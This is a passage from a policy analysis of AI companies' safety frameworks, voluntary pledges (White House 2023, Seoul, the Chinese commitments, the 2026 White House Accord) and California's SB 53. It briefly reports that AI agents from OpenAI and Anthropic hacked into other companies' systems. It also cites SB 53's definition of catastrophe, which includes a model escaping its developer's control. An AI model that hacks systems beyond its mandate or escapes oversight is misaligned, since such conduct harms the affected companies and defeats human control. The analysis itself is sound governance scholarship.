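| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | 2024, after the summit | |
| Naver (South Korea) | AI Safety Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | |
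| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | 1.1, July 2025 |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | |
| Cohere (Canada) | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | Between the summit and March 2025 | |
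| xAI | Risk Management Framework | February 2025, as a draft | August 2025 |
| NVIDIA | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025, last of the twelve | |

Safety frameworks spread well beyond the companies with the most capable models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) counts only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as leaders in model capabilities. Naver and Cohere also published frameworks, although they were less likely to soon build a model that crossed a dangerous threshold.

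METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six companies that had signed the Seoul pledge without publishing a framework, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the pledge nor published a framework.

### What the other companies copied

METR's December 2025 edition divides the frameworks into nine elements and records which companies included each one. All twelve companies describe safeguards for released models, some form of oversight, and plans to update the policy. Eleven cover the protection of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine say when or how often they will test. Only seven promise tests designed to draw out everything a model can do. Without such tests, a company may underestimate what a determined attacker could get from the model.

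The thresholds in a safety framework can be lenient. For example, one of xAI's conditions for releasing a system is that it answers dishonestly less than half the time on a test called MASK.

The companies also chose much the same dangers, most commonly biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Amazon's list matches Anthropic's almost exactly. Google DeepMind and NVIDIA also include manipulation, and NVIDIA and Cohere include unlawful discrimination.

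This selection affects the agenda as well as the standard. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for which risks belong in their frameworks, one of which requires the harm to be "instantaneous or irremediable". Deskilling, which is slow and perhaps reversible, would probably fail that criterion. A framework can therefore exclude a subject without anyone arguing against it, which is close to what Bachrach and Baratz meant by nondecision-making.

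The pause pledge spread too, but in weaker and more varied forms. METR finds conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks and conditions for halting deployment in nine. Microsoft promises to pause both if it finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate. OpenAI would halt work on a model with the most dangerous capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards, though its leadership may accept the remaining risk when deciding whether to release a model. Google DeepMind only gives examples of what would make further development acceptable. Meta would stop if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so a danger that a competitor's model already posed might not count.

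### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks against risk management practices in nuclear power, aviation and finance. They turned those practices into 65 criteria, such as whether a company states how much risk it will accept, and grouped them under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Each framework received between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a definite promise scored higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked that the scores were consistent.

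The table sets their overall scores beside METR's finding on the pause pledge.

| Developer | Overall score (Stelling and colleagues) | Conditions for halting development (METR) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Yes |
| Microsoft | 18% | Yes |
| Amazon | 18% | No |
| xAI | 16% | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | Yes |
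| Magic | 11% | Yes |
| Naver | 10% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | No |

The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. They also measure promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI had committed to sharing results but released Grok 4 without the usual public summary of its tests. A company with good but unpublished procedures, on the other hand, would score badly. The study discloses that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, which came third. The scoring also involves so much judgement that Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI means very little.

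The two assessments don't quite agree on the pause pledge. Stelling and colleagues gave their highest mark for it, 50%, to OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI. But METR does not credit xAI with any condition for halting development, and xAI says only that it "may" temporarily shut a system down. Microsoft promises outright to pause, yet Stelling and colleagues gave it 25% or less. Both assessments support the point that few companies have bound themselves tightly, but the ranking on this criterion is shaky.

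Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company would score 54% if it adopted the best existing version of every commitment. No company achieved that score, which is three times the median of 18%. If competitors reliably matched each other's best promises, the gap would be much smaller.

For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score went to a company outside the five frontier developers. G42 was the only company with a dedicated management committee for AI risk, and Amazon gave the fullest account of its security. Perhaps the larger developers can learn from them. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that a company far from the frontier can make ambitious promises more easily because it faces less pressure to carry them out.

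### Anthropic's 2026 revision

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its policy on 24 February 2026. It had previously described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. It removed that language and the promise to pause that it implied.

In its place, Anthropic separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. Its own commitments are fairly modest, such as keeping at least its existing ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons. The more demanding measures are now recommendations. One is security good enough to stop a state from stealing model weights. Another is that a developer whose model crosses certain thresholds should give a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely. Anthropic says it will promote these recommendations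 but does not promise to follow them alone.

Anthropic also added two kinds of document, Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. It will publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall danger from its models and explaining why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover unreleased models used inside the company if Anthropic judges that they add significantly to the risk. The Roadmap lists goals for security and other safety work. These goals are not binding, but Anthropic says missing them would reflect poorly on it.

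Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first and then warmed to it. They had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they preferred an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would break. None of its existing protections became weaker. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact, and that outside review of a Risk Report is required only in narrow circumstances. They also blame Anthropic for letting people believe the old pledge was firmer than it was.

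Karnofsky, who led the revision, accepts that last criticism. He says he had pushed for the change for about a year, mainly because he thought the old policy was badly designed. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would cross the next major thresholds within two years. The policy would then have called for protection against state-backed thieves, which he thought the company could not build in time without pausing, perhaps for years. This gave everyone involved a reason to conclude that a model fell below the threshold. Karnofsky does not think Anthropic made unreasonable judgements, but he says he felt that pressure.

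He also doubts that a pause would have alarmed anyone else. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He argues that a company that paused amid such uncertainty would seem to be raising a false alarm.

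Karnofsky and the GovAI researchers disagree about what kind of problem the race is. Williams and Freund think Anthropic's main justification is a collective action problem of the kind Felstead describes, and that the problem is real. Karnofsky says he does not see the race as a coordination problem. He thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would treat another company's pause as an opportunity.

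That observation does not settle the matter, because each company in a standard collective action problem would also rush ahead if a competitor stopped. Karnofsky's case would be different if some company refused to slow down even when everyone else agreed to. He believes such companies exist but does not name them, so outsiders cannot check this claim.

An agreement that all developers trusted could solve the problem if Williams and Freund are right, but at least one developer would have to be forced if Karnofsky is right. On either view, one company's example would not be enough to make the others pause, so Anthropic has a reason to want strong regulation. Williams and Freund think Anthropic has campaigned for this less than its own reasoning requires.

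### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's pause pledge was conditional from the start. A footnote in the 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version replaced this with a condition that was much easier to meet: Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

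OpenAI's April 2025 framework has a similar clause, which lets the company loosen its safeguards when a competitor does less. The reasoning is that if someone else already offers a model that can help build a weapon, a second such model adds little danger.

Google DeepMind applies the same kind of comparison to theft. It may treat a model's security as adequate if it is at least as strong as that of other models with similar capabilities.

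Each company's reasoning may be sound on its own, but together the clauses can lower everyone's standards. If one developer drops a safeguard, a second may follow because the first did, and a third then has two precedents. Stelling and colleagues warn of this collective weakening. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes conditions that make it likely. A young technology has no mature standard, so industry practice becomes the baseline, and developers write, apply and enforce their own scaling policies. The paper compares this with NASA before the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*, when each flight that survived damage to its seals made the next launch easier to approve.

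Version 3.0 contains a clause that works in the opposite direction. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections are more effective than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome the clause as support for a race to the top and urge other companies to copy it.

The clause applies only in limited cases. Suppose a competitor invents a filter that blocks twice as many dangerous requests and adds 1% to the cost of running a model. Anthropic would have to try to install the filter if it had strong evidence that the filter worked and could do so for about the same money. That evidence may be hard to get, because developers publish little about their defences. If the filter would cost Anthropic ten times as much, the promise would not apply. The clause also doesn't require Anthropic to move first,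 so if every developer adopted it, they could all wait for another to act.

Anthropic's old policy started from high standards, which the company could lower if others fell short. Williams and Freund describe the new policy as starting from lower standards, with Anthropic adopting stronger measures only if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

### Who else retreated

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return. But some developers had begun weakening theirs before version 3.0, so a weaker commitment at another company would not by itself show that the company was following Anthropic.

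xAI is the best-documented case. Its draft of February 2025 committed the company to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying the police immediately in some circumstances. In the August version, the commitment to outside testing was gone and xAI "may" notify the police. xAI also removed specific capability thresholds from the draft. Grok 4, which it had released in July, exceeded those thresholds on tests of cyberattack skills.

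OpenAI had also weakened its commitment to look for new categories of risk. The first version of its framework set up a group to do this, since its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. By the time Stelling and colleagues graded the second version, no company had a real commitment of this kind.

The clearest difference is that Anthropic explained its change. Stelling and colleagues contrast its long public reasoning with other changes made without clear justification. An explanation lets outsiders argue with the decision, but it also gives competitors a defence they can reuse if they do the same.

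New commitments spread more slowly, at least at first. When Williams and Freund wrote in early 2026, no other frontier developer was explaining its model release decisions in the structured way that Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

### Does this amount to a race to the top?

In the argument for a race to the top, one company adopts a stricter standard and keeps its customers. Competitors can then no longer claim that the standard is unaffordable, and regulators, job applicants and business buyers ask why they haven't adopted it. The competitors match it to protect their reputations. Once enough companies have adopted the standard, a government can make it law, and the first company can move on to a stricter one.

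Karnofsky's version has changed with experience. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and the wording to improve their behaviour. He now expects companies to adopt loose policies, employees who believe in those policies to do good work, and competitors then to match whatever outsiders can see. Under this more modest theory, the published text is a poor guide to whether the race is working.

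Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework. It was still small at the time, so its size gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind no reason to follow it. However, METR had the idea first, and some of the credit that now goes to Anthropic belongs to METR.

The copying of details is harder to interpret. Williams and Freund say that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and some of the resemblances are specific. Anthropic schedules tests by both elapsed time and growth in computing power, and Naver tests every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. Microsoft, like Anthropic, specifies that its models must not help people with a science or technical education to build a weapon.

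But some of the frameworks use terms closer to those of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Microsoft grades "tracked" capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, which is closer to OpenAI's vocabulary. Amazon's "Critical Capability Thresholds" resemble Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". None of the other eleven companies adopted Anthropic's name, "Responsible Scaling Policy". The later companies probably consulted several frameworks, and they mainly share with Anthropic the structure of thresholds, tests and safeguards, which METR had proposed first.

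Common causes explain much of the rest. METR has published example frameworks and offers to help companies write their own, so it may have been a source for any of the twelve, as consultants were for WNET. SaferAI's work for G42 is a confirmed case of outside help. The Seoul pledge is the most important common cause, since nine of the eleven followers published only after it.

All twelve developers with published frameworks had signed the Seoul pledge. Alibaba and DeepSeek had not signed, and although Anthropic's policy was public, they had published no framework when Stelling and colleagues made their count. This suggests that Anthropic's example was not enough without the pledge. The evidence is weak, because companies that already meant to publish were more likely to sign, and Chinese developers answer to a different government. The three frameworks that existed before the pledge may also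 have contributed to it, in which case Anthropic had some influence through the pledge.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the best candidates for direct influence because they published their frameworks before the pledge and so could not have been responding to it. They could still have been responding to METR's proposal, which Karnofsky and METR were promoting to the industry at the time.

The case for influence is weakest on promises that might have forced a company to delay or give up a product, because the followers were most cautious about these. Eight of the twelve companies scored 25% or less on the commitment to halt development. Karnofsky offers one example of a policy leading to real effort, but it is an insider's account and concerns Anthropic, the leader, rather than a follower. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to misuse for chemical and biological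 weapons without something very like its policy, because the work needed many departments that had other priorities.

The new Risk Reports could provide another test of Anthropic's influence. But a competitor that starts publishing similar reports may be responding to the law, because California and the European Union already expect large developers to report much of the same information to regulators. A public list of safety goals like Anthropic's Roadmap would be better evidence, if no law required one and the competitor had to delay a product to meet those goals.

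## Public commitments: who drafts, who signs, who keeps them

Most of the twelve companies published their safety frameworks only after promising to at Seoul, so whoever shaped that promise also helped shape the frameworks. Different parties can influence a public commitment by drafting it, recruiting others to sign it, or deciding how strictly the signatories must follow it. Suppose a company drafts a promise of "regular outside tests" and a president gets its competitors to sign it. The company has chosen the subject, but if each signatory can decide whether "regular" means every month or every third year, the signatories control how much testing they must do.

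| Pledge | Who drafted or arranged it | Who signed | Main promises | If a company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | The Biden administration brokered it | 7 companies, later 16; not xAI or Mistral | Testing, security, public reporting | No monitoring or penalty |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | The British and South Korean governments announced it | 16 companies, later 20; only one Chinese developer at first | A safety framework with thresholds; no development or release in the extreme case | No penalty |
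| Chinese commitments, December 2024 | An industry alliance guided by a ministry | 17 Chinese companies | Testing, transparency, data security | Self-regulation, with a ministry behind it |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, with help from Nvidia's chief executive and officials | 6 companies; not Microsoft or Amazon | Internal controls, audits, a board committee | No penalty |

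### The White House list of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to attack their own models to find weaknesses (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect unreleased model weights, and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also agreed to help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, report what their models could and could not do, study risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, signed in September, and Apple signed in July 2024.

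It is unclear how much of the wording came from the companies. Fortune (2023) described the promises as brokered by the administration. The best clue to whose practice they reflected is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scored how well the signatories had kept them. The seven original signatories averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%. Both groups had had more than 15 months to comply, so the researchers suspect that the list suited the first group's business better. If so, those seven companies were partly promising to do what they already did.

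The original text also covered only future models more powerful than GPT-4 and every other model then released. A company some way behind the frontier could have signed it and still released its next model untested. The September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best one, which gave the promises some force for companies like Cohere.

No one was assigned to interpret the promises. Fortune noted that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action", and the companies intended to follow them until regulation covered the same issues.

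### How well companies kept the 2023 promises

Wang and colleagues turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They looked for answers in what the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed in 75.6% of cases, and the whole team discussed the rest. Vague wording in the pledge was a main reason for the disagreements, and it leaves companies room to choose the reading that suits them.

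The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (both 66.7%). Apple came last with 13.3%. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is one question out of 30, so it means little.

Companies did best where a promise also served their business. All 16 described their models' capabilities, which is a normal part of selling them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average for protecting model weights was about 17%, and eleven companies scored nothing. (The paper also gives 22.9%, but its scores for individual companies rule that out.)

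These figures measure public evidence of compliance, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero on security, even though only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything. Other parts of the scoring were generous. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Many companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images because they made no models that produce them.

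The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. They averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. The Forum publishes technical reports partly to help companies comply with voluntary commitments, so its members also influence how those commitments are interpreted. A smaller company unsure what a vague promise requires may turn to a guide that the largest developers helped write. The members' high scores don't show that the guides work, because large companies also have more staff to document what they do.

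### What the Seoul pledge added

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, but the text drew heavily on earlier work. In the copy held by AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024), the paragraph on "current best practices" lists the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have chosen that order independently.

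The rest of the pledge resembles the safety frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Each signatory promised to publish a framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which a risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. In the extreme case, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". METR had proposed the idea of such frameworks and Anthropic had adopted it first. Within a year, sixteen companies had promised to do the same, which is the best evidence in any of the four pledges that careful companies can spread their practice.

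Recruitment was less successful in China. Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the pledge's creators approached Chinese companies before the summit, but only Zhipu signed. The UK government added more names to its *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 7 February 2025, just before the frameworks were due. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories, including NVIDIA.

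The pledge left interpretation largely to the signatories. Each company had to consult "trusted actors", such as its government, about thresholds, but it set its own thresholds and judged whether a model had crossed them. *New voluntary commitments*, a forum post from the time, pointed out that the text did not settle where the thresholds should be or whether the safeguards were sufficient. A company could therefore promise to stop at a threshold that no model was likely to reach.

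Some companies also limited their promises in the frameworks themselves. Meta promised protection against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of its own measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Neither condition appears in the Seoul text.

There was already reason to doubt that governments would insist on compliance. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of four major developers had not given the British AI Safety Institute the access to unreleased models they had agreed to at the previous summit.

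### How well companies kept the Seoul promises

The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded the sixteen original signatories when the February deadline passed. Ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group also found the risk thresholds vague at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. A campaigning organisation's grades involve a good deal of judgement, but it is easier to check whether a company has published a framework, and METR's list also shows signatories without one.

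Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve published frameworks low scores, which suggests that companies could meet the deadline with a document that committed them to very little.

At Seoul, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all promised not to develop or release a dangerous model. By July 2026, all four had weakened their own pause pledges. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called this "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

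It is harder to decide whether these companies broke the Seoul pledge. Anthropic's 2026 revision makes its most demanding measures depend on the rest of the industry. This seems to conflict with the pledge, which contains no exception for a company whose competitors are less careful. But the pledge also lets a company change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and Anthropic published them at length. xAI removed specific thresholds from its draft, and Stelling and colleagues found that it had not clearly justified doing so. By that standard, xAI's change looks like the clearer breach, though no one had the authority to rule on either case.

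Mistral, which signed at Seoul and got an F in the institute's index, told Axios that the index penalises companies whose customers can modify their models and add their own safeguards. It also called "a handful of companies deciding, behind closed doors, what's safe for everyone else" a risk in itself. Mistral has a commercial interest in that argument, but a pledge built on the frameworks of three large developers may suit the way they sell AI better than the way Mistral does.

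### A Chinese pledge without red lines

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance led the effort, and a think tank under the country's industry and information technology ministry announced it. Singer thinks the Seoul pledge directly inspired the text, because the two are very similar and sometimes use identical language. Both include red-teaming, transparency, research on risks, and using AI to solve global problems.

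Those shared promises were already in the White House list of 2023. The Chinese text left out the part of the Seoul pledge that came from safety frameworks, which set red lines that a model must not cross and the steps to take if it does. Within eighteen months, DeepSeek had therefore signed some form of the list agreed in Washington, but without the safety framework practice that Anthropic had pioneered. This helps explain why DeepSeek could sign a safety pledge and still publish no framework.

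Singer suggests that the Chinese government was using AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate the technology. The text also has more on securing data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source models, which Chinese developers are particularly good at. The drafters seem to have taken what suited their industry and government and adapted the rest.

The alliance recruited companies that the Seoul pledge had failed to attract. Chinese companies have closer ties to government than Western ones, so they had good reason to join an effort backed by a ministry. Singer adds that in China a policy idea gains legitimacy from having Chinese roots. Foreign drafters can therefore influence the text of a Chinese commitment even though they could not have persuaded companies there to sign it.

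The ministry's backing may matter more than any formal penalty. The alliance's recommendations and an industry pledge from 2019 and 2020 became the basis for Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signs such a pledge has reason to expect parts of it to become compulsory.

### How Meta's chief executive came to draft the Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026, began at a state dinner. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traces the idea to a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. They discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (NDTV, 2026). Zuckerberg then spoke to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and sent a draft to other executives before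 they met Trump.

Politico's sources also called Zuckerberg the accord's chief architect (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Two of them added that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. All the sources are anonymous and Meta declined to comment, but two news organisations gave the same basic account.

Although Meta was neither the most safety-minded developer nor the leader in AI sales, it influenced the Accord, apparently through Zuckerberg's access to politicians and his readiness to write a draft before anyone else did. When time is short, the other parties tend to amend the first draft rather than start again.

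Huang helped win support for the draft. Some of the other signatories depend heavily on Nvidia's chips, which gave them a reason to listen to him, though nothing in these accounts suggests he used this as a threat. Trump, who hosted the lunch where the executives agreed on the text, was another source of pressure.

Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that AMD and Palantir executives also attended and that their companies did not sign either. Zuckerberg later wrote that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed to the controls. That is fair if it means the companies with the most capable models, but Microsoft and Amazon also train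 their own models.

### What the Accord requires

The Accord fits on one page and has four layers. As quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will:

1. monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems in unintended ways;
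2. give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems;
3. work with an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the controls;
4. have an independent committee of its board oversee the work and receive the reports.

The clause on hacking probably reflects events at the time more than any company's earlier policy. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. Any drafter would have had reason to include the clause, so its presence is little evidence of Meta's influence.

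Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and at first it had no deadlines. On 3 December, the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed some dates (CNA, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company would form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it would have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance. Missing a date still carries no penalty, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026).

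The dates make it easier to see whether a company has hired an auditor, but they don't determine what the auditor does. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. One company could let its auditor test unreleased models for three months, another could give its auditor a week to read policy documents, and both could claim to have complied. An embedded evaluator, with standing access to a company's internal work, would be harder to restrict this way.

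Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors and sees a "giant loophole" in the arrangement. The gap is real, even though her firm sells accredited AI audits and would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

The signatories also keep much of the power to interpret the text, because they have agreed to meet and set standards and best practices themselves. The December meeting gave the government some role in this, at least in the timing.

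### Careful practice or the least willing signatory?

These pledges can be read as spreading the habits of careful companies to the rest. A rival reading is that a pledge every large company can sign will require no more than the least willing of them will accept. Suppose five companies would agree to outside audits every six months and a sixth would agree only to "periodic" ones. A drafter who needs all six signatures will settle for periodic audits. The sixth company has in effect vetoed the stricter requirement, perhaps without having to object, since a drafter who knows its views may never propose anything stricter.

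This reasoning depends on whose signature the drafter needs. The Accord went ahead without Microsoft and Amazon, so their wishes did not set its limits, but it would have looked much weaker without OpenAI or Google.

All six signatories already had safety frameworks, but the Accord asks for more oversight than many existing frameworks did. Seven of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 0% on internal audit, and only Anthropic's described in detail a senior executive responsible for risk. xAI had dropped its commitment to outside testing in 2025, so signing the auditor clause moves it back towards stricter practice.

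Agreement is also easiest on oversight. Stelling and colleagues found that the median score for oversight was 20%, while a company could reach 75% by copying the best of its peers. This gap was larger than in any other area. They suggest that companies can borrow oversight arrangements from other industries. The Accord's four layers closely resemble the checks on a listed company's accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. Companies could agree to these layers without agreeing on which AI capabilities are too dangerous.

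The Accord commits its signatories to much less than the frameworks do on handling dangerous models. None of its four layers sets a capability threshold, requires companies to protect model weights from theft, or requires them to stop training or release if their safeguards fail. METR had found conditions for halting development in the frameworks of five of the six signatories, all except xAI, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise to pause. The Accord would omit such a promise if it could include only what its least willing signatories would accept.

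But the omission has other possible explanations. Zuckerberg may not have wanted a pause clause, or the executives may have thought it too complicated for a page written within days. To show that xAI or any other company vetoed the clause, we would need an earlier draft that included it and evidence of who objected.

The Seoul pledge is the strongest counterexample to the second reading, because its text went further than most signatories' practice and nine more companies then published frameworks. But the least willing companies had no need to weaken the text, since they could sign it and interpret it loosely later. The Accord's wording on dangerous models is weaker, but its oversight requirements are more specific, so a company without an auditor or board committee will find it harder to claim it has complied.

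The standards due in January should provide better evidence of whose practice the Accord spreads. If they require monitoring that only the most careful signatories already do, the others will have to spend money or delay products to catch up. If every signatory already meets them, the second reading will look much stronger.

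## From company practice to law

Legislators turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty when they require every company to do at least what some already do. Such a bill is easier to pass because companies that say they already follow the practice can hardly call it impossible. Karnofsky had this route in mind for safety frameworks from the start. The drawback is that the companies whose practices the law is based on help decide what it covers, even if they never speak to a legislator.

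California's SB 53 openly turned company practice into law. In the law's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature declared that the major developers had already established safety frameworks "as an industry best practice". It added that some developers reported too little, so the state needed to make reporting compulsory. The legislature credited the major developers as a group and did not name any of them.

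### The stricter bill that came first

SB 53 was State Senator Scott Wiener's second attempt at an AI safety law. In 2024, the legislature passed his more demanding bill, SB 1047. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the earlier bill would have required safety protocols before training, outside audits and a way to shut models down. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a state board to oversee developers.

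OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and told Governor Gavin Newsom in August 2024 that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed it the following month. He agreed that the matter was urgent but said any rules had to be based on empirical evidence and keep up with the technology.

He then convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended more openness about companies' safety practices. SB 53 put some of the report's recommendations into law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the new bill as "much narrower than its predecessor", and the Assembly passed it by 45 votes to 7.

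The advocacy groups Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project sponsored SB 53. Eight business associations, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it. The Senate's lists of supporters and opponents, checked on 9 September 2025, included no frontier developer, although Anthropic had publicly endorsed the bill the day before.

OpenAI tried to change the bill in August 2025, urging Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. The final law contains a much narrower provision, which lets a state office accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on reporting accidents. OpenAI may have influenced this provision, but others could easily have asked for it, since many businesses dislike reporting the same thing twice.

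### What SB 53 kept and what it left out

SB 53 places its fullest duties on "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident in which a model materially contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The model must do so in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping its developer's or user's control. These are close to the dangers that companies had already chosen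 for their frameworks, and they again leave out deskilling. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so it would not cover a lawful military use of the kind over which Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract.

A framework must address ten subjects, including five of the nine elements in METR's comparison of company frameworks: capability thresholds, safeguards, security for model weights, oversight and updates. The law does not require developers to explain when they will test, how they will elicit a model's full capabilities, or what would make them halt development or a release. Most of the twelve published frameworks had included conditions for halting both. Legislators therefore adopted the structure these frameworks share but not their most demanding commitment. A developer must review its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model, but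 the law leaves that decision to the developer.

The legislature also went beyond the frameworks' common elements by requiring developers to describe how they use outside assessors, respond to serious incidents, and manage the risks of models that only their own staff use. Academics influenced the text as well, since the bill's sponsors traced the rules on internal use to the report by Newsom's experts and other rules to an index of developers' openness that Stanford researchers had compiled.

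The law's wording does not point to any one company. Its term "frontier AI framework" nearly matches the title of Meta's document and is quite unlike Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Policy", but it is too generic to be evidence of copying. The law's provision that thresholds may have several tiers fits Anthropic's safety levels and OpenAI's grades equally well.

The main change from a voluntary framework is that the state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own rules. If a developer promises in its framework to have every new model tested by outsiders, it breaks the law by skipping a test. But it can lawfully drop the promise first, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. The fine is also small for the companies it covers. At its October 2026 rate of sales, Anthropic takes in $1 million about every six and a half minutes.

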